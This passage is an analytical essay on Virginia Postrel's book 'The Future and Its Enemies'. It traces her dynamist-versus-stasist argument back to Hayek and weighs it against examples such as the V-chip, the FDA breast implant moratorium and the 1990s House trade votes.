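# The Future and Its Enemies: Virginia Postrel's case for dynamism against stasis

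## What the book argues and what it takes from Hayek

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the American journalist Virginia Postrel argues that the division between left and right explains less and less of politics, and that a dispute over whether anyone should direct or stop progress explains more. She calls the two sides dynamists and stasists. Dynamists accept an unplanned future and expect it to come out of many separate experiments, most of them small. Stasists want stasis, a future that stays stable or changes only according to a plan. Postrel narrows the ordinary word "dynamism" to mean "evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation", so a change that some authority simply orders does not count. The book openly sides with the dynamists.

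The introduction starts at Disneyland. In May 1998 the California park reopened Tomorrowland, the area that shows visitors the future, after rebuilding it for the third time. Jewel-coloured buildings, fruit trees and edible plants replaced the chrome and steel and the Mission to Mars ride. Some critics saw a loss of nerve, and the popular-culture scholar Norman Klein complained that the place was no longer about long-run planning. Postrel sees the changes as ordinary learning. Walt Disney had bulldozed and reshaped the whole site and had about as much control over it as anyone could expect to have, yet the park kept changing. It had to compete, so in 1987 it added a Star Wars ride, although Star Wars was not a Disney film. Its managers also learned from experience. Disney thought the Autopia, a ride with miniature cars, would teach children the rules of the road, but they wrecked thirty of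 the thirty-six cars, and the park rebuilt the ride to keep the rest in their lanes. The park also dropped its live circus after the animals kept escaping.

Disneyland is a clever but slightly awkward example, because it has an owner and a master plan, although paying visitors who could go elsewhere kept correcting that plan. Postrel accepts this and treats the park as one attempt at private control among millions. She objects to people who wanted to run everything that way, such as the novelist Ray Bradbury, who suggested that Walt Disney run for mayor of Los Angeles. When she attacks planning, she nearly always means a single plan for everybody.

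### Where the idea came from

Postrel had edited *Reason*, a libertarian monthly, since 1989. In C-SPAN's interview *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999), she traced the book's idea to the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day in 1990. She read green theorists on how societies ought to live, including E. F. Schumacher, who wrote *Small Is Beautiful*, rather than policy papers on air pollution. She was struck by how often they pictured the good society as a steady state, and nature as something that reaches a balance and stays there.

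Two essays followed in April 1990. "The Green Road to Serfdom", whose title plays on Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, ran in *Reason* under the line "At least the socialists claimed to like people". In "The Ideology Shuffle", published in The Washington Post, Postrel predicted that trade and immigration, then matters for specialists and interest groups, would become heated and would split people along the new line instead of the old one. In 1999 she told C-SPAN that this had happened.

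Postrel began the book in 1995 and spent about two and a half years writing it. She had already met backward-looking stasists among the greens, and the book adds a second kind, the technocrat, who welcomes the future as long as experts direct it. The title came from her husband, the economist Steven Postrel, and alludes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in which the philosopher Karl Popper attacked thinkers from Plato to Marx for supplying arguments against a society that stays open to criticism and correction. Postrel told C-SPAN that the open society was her subject too.

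### The argument from knowledge

Under the anecdotes lies an argument about what people can know. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The knowledge that matters for running a society is dispersed. Each person knows particular facts about a job, a street, a family or a taste, and no authority can gather them all.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people can do or judge but cannot fully put into words.
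3. Wants and circumstances keep changing, so even a perfect survey would soon be out of date.
4. Therefore no planner can pick the best outcome for everyone in advance.
5. Many separate trials, with customers, critics and rivals judging the results, can find what a planner would miss.
6. Progress is therefore a process of trying and correcting, and it has no final state.

Postrel explains the dispute over knowledge with two trees. A stasist pictures knowledge as a Los Angeles palm, with a tall trunk that everybody shares and a few fronds of special knowledge at the top. Planning would then be fairly easy, since whoever knew the trunk would know nearly everything. A dynamist pictures a spreading elm, which has a trunk of shared knowledge but holds most of what is known in its branches, and nobody knows all of them. Postrel applies the picture to companies as well as countries, since strategic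 planners at a head office can also mistake the elm for a palm. As an example of tacit knowledge from her own job, she told C-SPAN that she could recognise a good *Reason* article but could only partly explain what made it good.

The V-chip illustrates the first four steps. Congress wanted American homes to have this television device, which would block programmes above a chosen rating. Postrel recalls that everyone in the debates used the same example. They wanted to keep children from films like *Terminator 2*, but not from *Schindler's List*, Steven Spielberg's film about the Holocaust, which has violence and nudity but a serious purpose. When the ratings arrived, *Schindler's List* was the first programme on network television to get the M rating, which would have triggered the block for children and teenagers.

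The politicians could all sense the difference between the two films but had no category for it, which is the trouble with tacit knowledge. They also disagreed. Tom Coburn, a congressman from Oklahoma, denounced the network for showing *Schindler's List* at all. A finer rating scale might have supplied the missing category, but it would not have settled the disagreement, because Coburn and the others wanted different things for children, and imposing one rating on every household means overruling somebody. Postrel contrasts the V-chip with the internet filters that companies were already selling without a mandate, which offered parents many different standards. The contrast seems right, but she does not show that parents who used the filters ended up happier with what their children saw. A broader version of this problem is discussed below.

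### What Hayek supplied

Most of the book's premises come from Hayek (1899–1992), the Austrian-born economist and social philosopher whom Postrel calls the most important philosopher of dynamism. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against economists who treated running an economy as a calculation. The best use of resources would follow by logic if someone knew everybody's preferences, all the resources and all the techniques, but nobody ever does. That knowledge is scattered among different people in pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory.

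Hayek granted that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that it would lack knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Officials cannot collect this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians get their totals by lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concluded that the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot".

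That man has the opposite problem, since he knows little beyond his own yard. Hayek's solution is the price system. If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, its price rises. Users of tin economise or turn to substitutes, which become scarcer and more expensive, so the users of those adjust in turn. Hardly any of these people know what happened or where, and they do not need to. Hayek described prices as a system of telecommunications, a comparison Postrel repeated on C-SPAN.

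Hayek elsewhere calls this kind of order, which arises from many people's actions without a designer, a spontaneous order. He found the idea in the Scottish Enlightenment. In *Freedom, Reason, and Tradition*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he quotes the philosopher Adam Ferguson on institutions that are "the result of human action but not the execution of human design". Language and common law are standard examples. Postrel's "emergent, complex messiness", a phrase she takes from the economist Brian Arthur, means much the same thing, a pattern that nobody designed and whose future form nobody can predict.

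Postrel could have said more about the difficulty of applying Hayek's argument to things that have no price, which make up much of her material. No price guides the spread of a slang word or a way of raising children as the price of tin guides its use. Hayek had part of an answer. In 1945 he remarked that the same problem arises with language and most of our cultural inheritance, and in *The Constitution of Liberty* he included expressions of moral and aesthetic esteem alongside prices as signs that lead people to imitate what has succeeded. Postrel relies on criticism and competition. These are real signals, but they are vaguer than a price, which reduces a distant shortage to one number that a stranger can act on without knowing the cause. The case for leaving things alone is therefore less exact in culture than in the market for metals. The planner's case is no better there, since a ratings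 board has no prices to go by either.

Hayek also gave dynamists their slogan, "the party of life". In *Why I am Not a Conservative*, the postscript to *The Constitution of Liberty*, he looked for a name for his own position, which he described as that of "the party of life, the party that favors free growth and spontaneous evolution". "Liberal" had come to mean something else in America, and "libertarian" struck him as a manufactured word. He could not think of a better name and settled for calling himself an Old Whig. Nearly forty years later Postrel offered "dynamist", and her first chapter ends by calling dynamists the party of life. George Leef's review for the Foundation for Economic Education, *The Future and Its Enemies by Virginia Postrel* (1999), notes that she quotes Hayek's line.

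In the postscript, Hayek objected to placing socialists on the left, conservatives on the right and liberals in between, and proposed a triangle with each party pulling towards its own corner. He thought liberals differed from conservatives in being ready to let change run its course without knowing where it would lead. Postrel replaces the triangle with a single division between dynamism and stasis, and by then the main opponent had changed. *Reason*'s *After Socialism* records her telling the Mont Pelerin Society, the association of classical liberals that Hayek helped found in 1947, that socialism was no longer the main issue.

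### Doughnuts, beach volleyball and play

Postrel's largest addition to Hayek is a wider range of examples. Where Hayek wrote about tin, steamers and the common law, she writes about contact lenses, hairstyling, computer games and doughnuts. Citing The Wall Street Journal, she reports that Cambodians owned about 80 percent of California's doughnut shops, though doughnuts are not a Cambodian food. One refugee who worked in a doughnut shop noticed that the business needed little English and not much capital. He opened his own, others learned from him, and specialised suppliers grew up around them. No development agency would have thought of this business for them, yet they enlarged the market as well as buying up old shops.

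Beach volleyball is the most political example. At the 1996 Republican convention in San Diego, Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, brought the Olympic beach volleyball player Kent Steffes on stage. Gingrich said that nobody had imagined the sport thirty years earlier, and now people played it all over the world. He said no bureaucrat would have planned it, and that this was what freedom was about. The delegates clapped without quite knowing why. Liberal commentators called him weird, and the conservative Weekly Standard ran the headline "No more beach volleyball, please". Postrel thinks Gingrich was right, and that both camps missed his point because they considered play trivial.

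Postrel gives play a chapter of its own, written mainly against the sociologist Daniel Bell. In *The Cultural Contradictions of Capitalism*, Bell argued that capitalism rests on a puritan ethic of work and restraint and destroys that ethic by teaching people to enjoy themselves. Postrel answers that play is one of the sources of new things. On her account, the system stalls when hard-working people put their effort into blocking competitors or winning favours for their industry, and seldom because somebody wants a Nintendo game. This goes beyond Hayek's 1945 essay, in which he explained how people adapt to changes that have already happened, such as a shortage of tin. Postrel also asks where the changes start. Play is a fair part of the answer, though even beach volleyball, which began with people fooling about on a beach, needed a committee's vote to get into the Olympics.

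### Where tradition fits

Hayek respected tradition more than the slogan suggests. In *Freedom, Reason, and Tradition* he writes that a successful free society will probably always be, in large measure, "a tradition-bound society". On his view of knowledge, habits and rules that have survived generations of trial and error may hold more experience than any one person could state, so people do well to respect them even without knowing what they are for. In the postscript he credits reactionary writers such as Joseph de Maistre with understanding this better than liberals did, and he says there is a strong case for slow change in institutions and public policy.

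Postrel also uses the adjective "tradition-bound" in her first chapter, but she uses it to criticize reactionaries, who she says have "tradition-bound views of the good life". This does not flatly contradict Hayek, because he is defending shared rules of conduct, while she is attacking people who want to impose an inherited way of living on everyone else. She too wants basic rules that rarely change, and she uses the Cambodian doughnut shops partly to argue that progress never starts from scratch, as the Khmer Rouge tried to make it do. Hayek, in turn, complained that conservatives admire free growth only when it is safely in the past.

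Still, Hayek's theory gives a reason to take some resistance to change seriously. The critic Christopher Lasch admired a working-class Boston neighbourhood where people valued staying put over getting ahead. If old habits store tacit knowledge, the residents may know something about living together that they cannot put into words, and newcomers, new shops and higher rents may destroy it before anyone notices. Postrel lists Lasch among the reactionaries and gives this possibility little room. *F A Hayek was in fact a Conservative*, an essay from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, separates a temperamental dislike of change from a political tradition that accepts change so long as it arises spontaneously and is not imposed by design, and places Hayek in the second. People in that tradition are hard to place in Postrel's classification, because they share her objection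 to planners but do not, in the words of her introduction, "relish surprise".

### From failed plans to successful trials

Even if Postrel is right that planners know too little to succeed, it does not follow that leaving people free to try things will turn out well. The founder of a company has some local knowledge and a hunch, but she does not know what everyone wants either. We still need to explain why ignorance would make a planner fail but not her.

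The reply is that a planner makes one bet for everybody, while a thousand founders make a thousand bets. Most of them lose and other people copy the winners, so nobody has to know the winner beforehand. This reply works when the bets really differ, when the people judging can recognise a bad result in time to act on it, and when the loss is small and falls mostly on whoever placed the bet. The Autopia easily meets these conditions, since the crashes were in plain view and Disney paid for the cars. They are not met by a chemical that makes people ill twenty years later, or that harms neighbours who never bought it, and customers will keep rating it highly the whole time. Postrel asks in her introduction whether we see mistakes as permanent disasters or as correctable by-products of experiment, as if this were a question of temperament, but the answer depends mostly on the facts of each mistake.

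Her examples show that good things often arise without a plan, which some of her opponents needed to hear. But they cannot settle the argument, because they do not show how often this happens. Failures, such as sports that never caught on, get little attention and so are unlikely to be used as examples.

Hayek was more careful here than his admirers tend to be. In 1945 he judged systems by how fully they use the knowledge people already have. He conceded that the market's adjustments are probably never perfect, and claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features of the existing system, above all people's freedom to choose their own pursuits. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he promised only a high probability of a net gain, allowed that even the majority may suffer a serious setback, and described the rest of his case as a belief that freedom will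 on balance do more good than harm.

A critic can accept that bet on the average and still ask for exceptions, such as for a slow-acting chemical. Hayek's answer is that freedom granted only when its effects look good in advance is not freedom, and that no one can know beforehand which experiments are worth forbidding. This is convincing against a board that decides which sports or doughnut shops deserve to exist, but much less so where there is already evidence of harm and buyers cannot see the harm for themselves. Postrel told C-SPAN that people misread her as being for every change. Her position, she said, is that people should be free to try things and other people free to criticise them and compete with them. That position depends heavily on whether the criticism and competition work, and her five rules are her attempt to set out what would make them work.

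## Reactionaries, technocrats and dynamists: a divide across left and right

CNN's debate programme *Crossfire* put liberals on one side of the screen and conservatives on the other. Its first broadcast of 1995 was about the future. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against biotechnology and other new technologies, sat on the left with the host Michael Kinsley. Ed Cornish, president of the World Future Society, sat on the right with Pat Buchanan, a conservative columnist who had run for the Republican presidential nomination in 1992. Rifkin described the global high-tech economy as a destroyer of jobs, and Buchanan told him he sounded like a Pat Buchanan column. Rifkin said he was alarmed to agree with Buchanan again. Both men wanted the government to bring back an older world of work.

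Postrel opens her first chapter with this broadcast and attributes the two men's agreement to the end of the Cold War. While the Soviet Union existed, how to deal with it mattered more than any views Buchanan and Rifkin might have shared about factories or machines. Once it was gone, their agreements began to matter. She had seen early signs of this. Postrel (1990), in *The Ideology Shuffle*, wrote that the right's "anti-communist glue" was evaporating, and reported that the staff of *Chronicles*, a magazine of traditionalist "paleoconservatives", had held a picnic for Rifkin the previous autumn, when the Berlin Wall came down.

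Stasists' fears had also changed. In 1967 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advanced technology required planning and had made the market obsolete. As late as 1974, the Nixon administration was preparing to ration petrol at 41 gallons a month for some drivers and 37 or 33 for those in cities with better public transport. Young radicals of that period hated "the system" because it was too controlled, but by the 1990s stasists were complaining that nobody controlled it.

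The Cold War explanation fits Buchanan and Rifkin well, but it cannot be used to predict what will divide people next. When one major conflict ends, people can regroup around religion, race or schools as easily as around their views of the future.

### Stability as the aim

Postrel sorts stasists by what they value most. Reactionaries value stability. They want to restore a real or imagined past and keep it from changing, and their ideal is the self-sufficient family farm or the close urban neighbourhood. Buchanan longed for the rootedness of his father's life, spent in one place and one job, and wanted to control international trade because it disrupts such lives. E. F. Schumacher wrote that "the central concept of wisdom is permanence" and praised life in Burma as less strained than life in rich countries. He complained that modern transport had made people "footloose", and compared a mobile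 society to a cargo ship whose loose load slides when the ship tilts and sinks it.

Kirkpatrick Sale, an environmentalist who ended his speeches by smashing computers with a sledgehammer, proposed towns of five to ten thousand people that would trade with nobody. Christopher Lasch, who began on the left and later became a critic of it, was disappointed that Reagan's conservatives would not accept limits on economic growth or on the conquest of nature.

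Greens and Buchanan do resemble each other, odd as it seems to put them in one category. In 1930 the Agrarians, a group of Southern conservatives, complained that industrial progress "never proposes a specific goal; it initiates the infinite series", and a green theorist could have written the same. Postrel objects only to imposing the quiet life on others. In Reason's *The Green Road to Serfdom*, she wrote that the environmentalist Stephanie Mills was welcome to her farm in Michigan. Sale's towns would be equally harmless if people could join and leave them freely. A tariff is different because everybody who buys the goods has to pay it.

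Green reactionaries also had a scientific model for the unchanging society. The American ecologist Frederic Clements held that an ecosystem passes through a series of stages until it reaches a "climax", a balanced state that lasts until something disturbs it. His opponent Henry Gleason thought that chance played a much larger part, and that an ecosystem consisted of whichever species arrived first and competed successfully. According to Reason's *The Art of Managing Nature*, most ecologists sided with Clements for most of the twentieth century. Someone who believes that a forest left alone settles into a permanent order may conclude that a society should too, and that change is a kind of damage.

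Postrel replies that nature keeps changing. Her example is the Hutcheson Memorial Forest in New Jersey, which Rutgers University bought in the 1950s and meant to preserve by leaving it alone. But the oaks failed to reproduce, and maples began to take over. Fire scars in the stumps of dead trees showed that the undergrowth had burned every decade or so before Europeans arrived. Indians had set these fires, which favoured oaks over maples. Naturalists had mistaken the resulting oak forest for untouched nature.

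The forest example works against anyone who believes that nature has one proper state. But the oak forest was fairly stable as long as people kept burning it, and a reactionary could answer that a village, like an oak wood, is worth the upkeep. Whether forests keep changing or reach a lasting climax does not show whether societies ought to change.

The fact that nature is always changing also doesn't settle what people should protect. *Environmental Ethics* gives the example of Yellowstone, where it is unclear whether preserving the park means putting fires out or letting them burn if it has no fixed natural condition. Somebody still has to choose, and a poisoned river is worse than a clean one even though both change all the time. The ecologist Daniel Botkin, Postrel's source for the New Jersey forest, notices the same difficulty among his colleagues. He writes that many of them deny that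 nature has a balance but assume one as soon as they are asked to draft a policy or a legal term.

### Control as the aim

Technocrats, the stasists who want experts to direct the future, value control. Their ideal institution is the regulated monopoly or the independent agency. The phrase "one best way" comes from Frederick Taylor, the engineer whose "scientific management" sought the single correct method for each factory job. Reformers of the Progressive Era, in the early twentieth century, applied the idea to government. In *The Promise of American Life* (1909), Herbert Croly argued that the country would not fulfill its promise if Americans expected a better future to come about on its own.

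Postrel calls Ross Perot, the Texas businessman who ran for president in 1992 and 1996, the purest technocrat in recent American politics. Perot wanted to set ideology aside, bring in the best experts and work things out. He complained that IBM and General Motors were shrinking when they ought to be growing. Postrel treats President Clinton's failed health care plan as the model of technocratic government. It would have created a National Health Board and regional alliances with monopoly powers, imposed price controls, and fixed the ratio of specialists to primary care doctors. She objects mainly that it left little room for anyone to try a different kind of medical care.

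Car air bags are a smaller example. After air bags injured children and small adults, regulators would let owners disconnect them only for reasons the regulators considered good. A spokesman told The New York Times that claustrophobia was not a good enough reason.

In the 1996 campaign, Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, promised "a bridge to the twenty-first century", a clever reply to their opponent Bob Dole, who had offered a bridge to a better past. Postrel reads the slogan as technocratic, because a bridge is a fixed structure between two known points. Experts design it before anyone crosses, and nobody can move it afterwards. In the 1999 speech that Reason published, she contrasted the bridge with a web to which markets keep adding new points and paths.

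The comparison suits Clinton's health plan better than his bridge slogan, since a bridge does not dictate where people go after they cross it. Postrel's labels also fit ideas better than people, and she described both Clinton and Newt Gingrich as mixed. She was milder about Clinton on C-SPAN, where she called him primarily a technocrat with a little of the dynamic vision in his rhetoric. She considered Gingrich even more mixed. In 1984 he wanted to "shape" computer technology into a coherent picture, but by 1995 he wanted the government to stop designing space shuttles.

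Gore matters most to Postrel's argument because she finds both kinds of stasis in him. As a senator in 1986 he called for a commission on genetic engineering, and he had praised *Algeny*, Rifkin's book against biotechnology, as insightful. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992) he wanted to make rescuing the environment the "central organizing principle for civilization" and dismissed moderate reforms as appeasement. Postrel concludes that Gore "plays the technocrat, but he serves a reactionary cause". That seems too strong, because a commission can approve new technology, and Gore also promoted an "information superhighway" and did not share Sale's dislike of trade.

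### How machinery for managing change comes to stop it

Reactionaries and technocrats began as enemies. The 1960s counterculture rebelled against rule by experts, so Postrel has to explain how its heirs came to depend on expert agencies.

In her account, technocrats first build an agency to manage some kind of change, such as new drugs or new buildings. The agency makes people with new ideas ask for permission, so they have to prove their case while their opponents only have to raise doubts. Getting permission takes hearings, studies and lawyers, which give opponents chances to object or delay. Reactionaries could never persuade most Americans to give up their computers or their strawberries in January, but they can use this process to keep new things from being built or sold. They can get officials to give more weight to their concerns, even as the officials still talk about science and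 risk, or they can wear the applicant out.

Postrel lists many tools of this kind. Environmental impact statements can hold up development, and Rifkin used them against genetic engineering. Planning law can keep out Wal-Mart. An agency's purpose can reverse while its powers stay the same. The Army Corps of Engineers once built subsidised dams in the name of progress and later blocked private development to protect wetlands. Two critics of technology, Richard Sclove and Jeffrey Scheuer, called for "no innovation without evaluation", and none without regulation or public participation. In her 1990 essay for Reason, Postrel quoted a German Green who said that grassroots democracy had sounded wonderful before the party entered parliament, but centralised solutions now seemed far more effective.

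People also moved the other way. Perot's followers were technocrats who had lost faith in the people running the system, and at their convention in 1995 they cheered Buchanan and the protectionist Democrat Marcy Kaptur.

The mechanism is convincing, but it does not depend on reactionaries. A shopkeeper who fears a cheaper rival can use the same planning hearing as a follower of Schumacher, and Postrel herself says that technocracy favours established lobbies. This strengthens her case against making people ask permission but weakens her case that a stasist alliance exists, because we cannot tell just from a shop being blocked whether a philosophy or a competitor was behind it.

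### The breast implant case

Postrel discusses at length the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 1992 decision to stop most sales of silicone-gel breast implants. The agency allowed them mainly for reconstruction after a mastectomy, and only for patients who joined long-term studies. Postrel blames the agency's wish for more power over medical devices and a campaign by feminists and opponents of technology, notably Sidney Wolfe of the Health Research Group.

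The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, defended the restrictions on breast implants in the New England Journal of Medicine. He wrote that the law required manufacturers to demonstrate safety and that the restrictions did not rest on "any judgment about values". Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, answered that he had given no value to enlarging healthy breasts, which made any risk unacceptable. Postrel agrees with Angell. Treating the implants as too dangerous for one woman but acceptable for another requires a judgment about whose reasons for wanting them are good enough.

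She is right that this was a judgment about values, but she does not show that the values were reactionary. Congress had put the burden of proof on manufacturers in 1976, and the companies had sold silicone implants since the 1960s without producing safety data that satisfied the FDA. A cautious official with no feelings about artificial bodies might have made the same decision. Saline-filled implants, which are just as artificial, stayed on sale for enlargement, so the moratorium was a poor way to stop women from altering their bodies.

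Later research mostly supported Postrel on the illnesses that people feared in 1992. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, found no convincing evidence that silicone implants cause connective-tissue disease or other illnesses affecting the whole body. It did find that ruptures, painful hardening of scar tissue and repeat operations were common. In November 2006 the FDA approved silicone-gel implants from Allergan and Mentor for breast reconstruction at any age and for breast enlargement from age 22. It required both companies to follow tens of thousands of women for ten years.

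Women who wanted these implants for enlargement had therefore waited fourteen years, which was a real loss. But Postrel had wrongly predicted that lawsuits would make the implants permanently too risky to sell in the United States.

In 2011 the FDA announced a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. It usually appears years after the operation, in the fluid or scar tissue around the implant. Most cases involved textured implants, whether filled with silicone or saline. In 2019 Allergan recalled its Biocell textured implants worldwide at the FDA's request.

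The lymphoma weakens Postrel's example, though it does not vindicate the moratorium, which was about other illnesses and left saline implants on the market. Postrel had called the evidence that implants cause serious health problems "nonexistent", but patients comparing notes cannot discover a rare cancer that takes years to appear. The trials that the FDA demands before approval would probably have missed it too, because the cases are too few and appear too late. Doctors found it by reporting individual cases after the implants were on sale. This is the kind of feedback Postrel would want, but regulators and medical societies had to collect it.

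### Letters, ballots and votes in Congress

Postrel relies mostly on trade and immigration for evidence that a new political division was forming. In 1994 Buchanan and Rifkin signed a letter opposing the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty system that was about to produce the World Trade Organization. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the New Right organiser Paul Weyrich, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly also signed it.

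In 1998 members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, voted on whether to call for lower net immigration to end American population growth. Gaylord Nelson, the founder of Earth Day, and Stewart Udall, a former Interior Secretary, supported the measure. Members rejected it by 60 percent to 40, though 40 percent is a lot for a proposal that shocked many people on the left. Postrel argues that a movement opposed to mobility will eventually support immigration restrictions, but most of these voters did not.

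Postrel's main example of a political victory for the reactionaries is the failure of "fast track" in 1997. Under fast track, the president negotiates a trade agreement and Congress accepts or rejects it without amendments. Postrel writes that a "reactionary coalition that defied the old categories" beat the bill, though the House never voted on it that year, as the title of *President's Request for Fast Track Authority Fails to Come to a Vote* (1998) indicates. Clinton's aides could count on only about 45 Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Nears Tight Vote on ‘Fast-Track’ Authority*. The House rejected the bill in September 1998.

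The party figures for NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, come from the Los Angeles Times (1993), and those for the other two votes from Brookings (2016). One independent also voted no each time.

| House vote | Democrats, for and against | Republicans, for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA, November 1993 | 102 to 156 | 132 to 43 | passed, 234 to 200 |
| GATT agreement, November 1994 | 167 to 89 | 121 to 56 | passed, 288 to 146 |
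| Fast track, September 1998 | 29 to 171 | 151 to 71 | failed, 180 to 243 |

The GATT vote fits Postrel's theory best. About two thirds of each party voted yes, so a member's party was almost no guide to their vote. The 1998 fast-track vote divided much more along party lines. About 85 percent of the Democrats who voted opposed the bill, while about two thirds of the Republicans supported it. Unions fought it and business groups backed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Call House Defeat of Fast-Track Trade Bill Bid to Humiliate Them* reports that some of the Republicans who voted no had many union members in their districts.

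The 1998 vote may exaggerate the gap between the parties. Democratic leaders accused the Republicans of holding it to embarrass them before an election, and Clinton (1998), in *Statement on House of Representatives Action on Reciprocal Trade Agreement Authorities Legislation*, said that renewing the authority was right but the timing was wrong. But few Democrats had supported the bill in 1997 either, when Clinton was lobbying hard for it. This split between the parties fits Postrel's 1990 essay better than her book. In the essay she said the Republicans had embraced dynamism and warned the Democrats against becoming the party of stasis, which puts the divide between dynamism and stasis quite close to the old one between left and right.

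An interview by the journalist Peter Beinart, which Postrel quotes, shows that the two sides had mixed enough for a conservative to borrow the left's figures, though he did not want to be associated with Nader. Cliff Stearns, a conservative Republican congressman from Florida, told Beinart that NAFTA had eliminated 500,000 jobs and named Public Citizen as his source. When Beinart pointed out that this was Nader's group, Stearns said, "Oh, let's not use that." Half a minute later he was quoting a liberal think tank partly funded by unions.

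A shared letter or vote shows only that people oppose the same thing, not that they share a view of the future. Steinem and Schlafly could both dislike GATT and agree about little else. If stasis and dynamism were replacing left and right, someone's vote on trade, immigration, biotechnology or planning should predict their votes on the other three better than party does. Postrel gives vivid examples of people crossing the left-right divide, but she does not attempt this test. Her evidence shows that the old coalitions were divided on some issues, but it does not show that new ones had formed.

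### One future or many

Postrel does not expect the stasists to stay together, because each wants a different fixed future for everyone, and if one won, the others would lose. Buchanan and Perot want to bring back the world of steelworkers and middle managers, while Sale condemns industry and cities altogether. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. regrets that the world economy has no "world polity" to govern it, but the nationalists who follow Buchanan despise every international body.

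Dynamists are fewer, she says, but they can differ widely because they need to agree only on an open-ended process. In the 1999 speech in Reason she counted among them the economist Larry Summers, then Treasury secretary, who said he had tried to teach students that "the invisible hand is more powerful than the hidden hand". She also included other "chastened technocrats" who had learned the limits of government, scientists who admired self-organising systems, and people from the counterculture who went on to build personal computers. Classical liberals like her, once on the right because they opposed socialism, became the right wing of this new group.

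It is a loose group. Doucet writes in *Dynamists vs. Stasists* that it is certainly not a proper coalition, and Postrel concedes in *Liberalism and Dynamism* that it has no common foreign policy.

Postrel is probably right that stasists could not govern together for long, but blocking things together is easier. People who want to stop a treaty or a superstore do not have to agree on what should replace it, because if they win, things stay as they are. Such an alliance can break up after every fight and form again for the next one. But dynamists need to agree on more than Postrel suggests. Summers and a libertarian may both praise trial and error and still disagree about who should pay when a trial goes wrong.

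## Five rules for a society that learns by trial and error

Postrel devotes the longest chapter of her book to rules, in answer to the common charge that people who oppose detailed regulation want a society without them. *The Bonds of Life*, an article in Reason that she adapted from the book, begins with a list of rules that her seven-year-old niece, Rachel, recited to her, including "Never eat old mayonnaise" and checking how deep the water is before you dive. Rachel's rules condense other people's experience, and a sensible person breaks one now and then. Postrel objects when legislators turn this kind of advice into law for everybody, with no exceptions, but she doesn't object to law itself. She writes that social life would fall apart if its rules kept changing unpredictably, just as living things could not exist if chemistry were arbitrary.

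Postrel told C-SPAN that she found her own rules by comparing systems that learn and asking what they had in common. She looked at markets, science, software that improves through simulated evolution, and buildings that people keep adapting. She came up with five:

1. People, alone or in groups, may act on their own knowledge.
2. The basic rules apply to simple, generic units, which people may combine in many ways.
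3. People can make lasting commitments that others can understand, believe and enforce.
4. The rules protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. Inside this framework, people can make more specific rules, which compete with one another.

These systems, like her anecdotes, are all successes, and Postrel did not look for any that followed her rules and still stagnated. A market and a computer program may also seem to share a rule only because she describes both loosely. The sociologist Alan Wolfe makes a similar criticism when he says her examples are metaphors.

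### Acting on one's own knowledge

Trial and error starts when somebody notices something and tries it, often for reasons an official would not understand. Postrel's best example is Habitat, an online world that Lucasfilm Games began building in 1985 for the Commodore 64 home computer. Players controlled cartoon figures called avatars, who could talk, trade, marry and start religions.

Morningstar and Farmer (1990), in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, describe how badly the designers predicted what players would do. They spent weeks building a treasure hunt they expected to last days. One player worked out the crucial clue in fifteen minutes and finished in about eight hours, before many others had started.

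The designers had also set some prices carelessly. One vending machine sold dolls for 75 tokens, and a pawn machine across town bought them for 100. Another sold crystal balls for 18,000 tokens, which players could resell for 30,000. A few players spent a night carrying dolls back and forth until they could afford a crystal ball, then did the same with those. By morning Habitat's money supply had grown fivefold. When the designers asked the richest players where the money came from, they answered, "We got it fair and square!" After enough surprises like this, the designers stopped planning most activities and instead helped players with whatever they were already doing, which worked far better.

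Licensing laws often break this rule. In 1966 the British hairdresser Vidal Sassoon, famous for precise cuts that needed no perming or hairspray, moved to New York. The state wanted him to pass a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, which he said nobody had used since silent films. He refused. The head of the cosmetology department said he would not take orders from "these damn foreigners", but Sassoon eventually got the regulators to promise a new test. The lawyer Philip Howard wanted officials to apply regulations with more common sense. Postrel uses the story against him, because New York's officials thought they were already doing that.

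Hairdressing is an easy case because a customer can see a bad haircut, and it grows out. Habitat is a harder case. Its players knew the prices better than the designers did, but a country whose money supply grew fivefold overnight would be in serious trouble. Luckily, the newly rich players spent their tokens on treasure hunts for the other players. The prices still needed correcting, which only the designers could do.

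### Generic units and free combination

Postrel argues that basic rules should deal with simple units and leave people to combine them, which protects the variety that trial and error depends on. A shipping container, for example, can hold chainsaws or Barbie dolls, and the crane driver does not need to know which. Similarly, the internet's basic protocols move standard packets between otherwise incompatible networks, whatever the packets contain, so later programmers could add uses that the protocols' designers had never imagined.

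In law, the generic unit is a person who can make a contract. The nineteenth-century legal historian Henry Maine wrote that progressive societies had moved "from Status to Contract", or from obligations fixed by birth to obligations people choose. Postrel also cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who argues in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* that contract law deals only with A and B, who are "colorless, odorless, and timeless", and has no special rules for landlords and tenants or for rich and poor.

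Officials break this rule when they write today's categories into law, for example by banning offices from homes. Postrel's gravest example is the segregation of Southern railways. In the late nineteenth century, black passengers bought first-class tickets and won in court when railways did not honour them. Postrel, drawing on the historian Edward Ayers, writes in *Reason* that the railway companies did not want to police race relations or pay for extra carriages. Southern legislatures then passed laws requiring separate accommodation, and the Supreme Court upheld Louisiana's law in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896).

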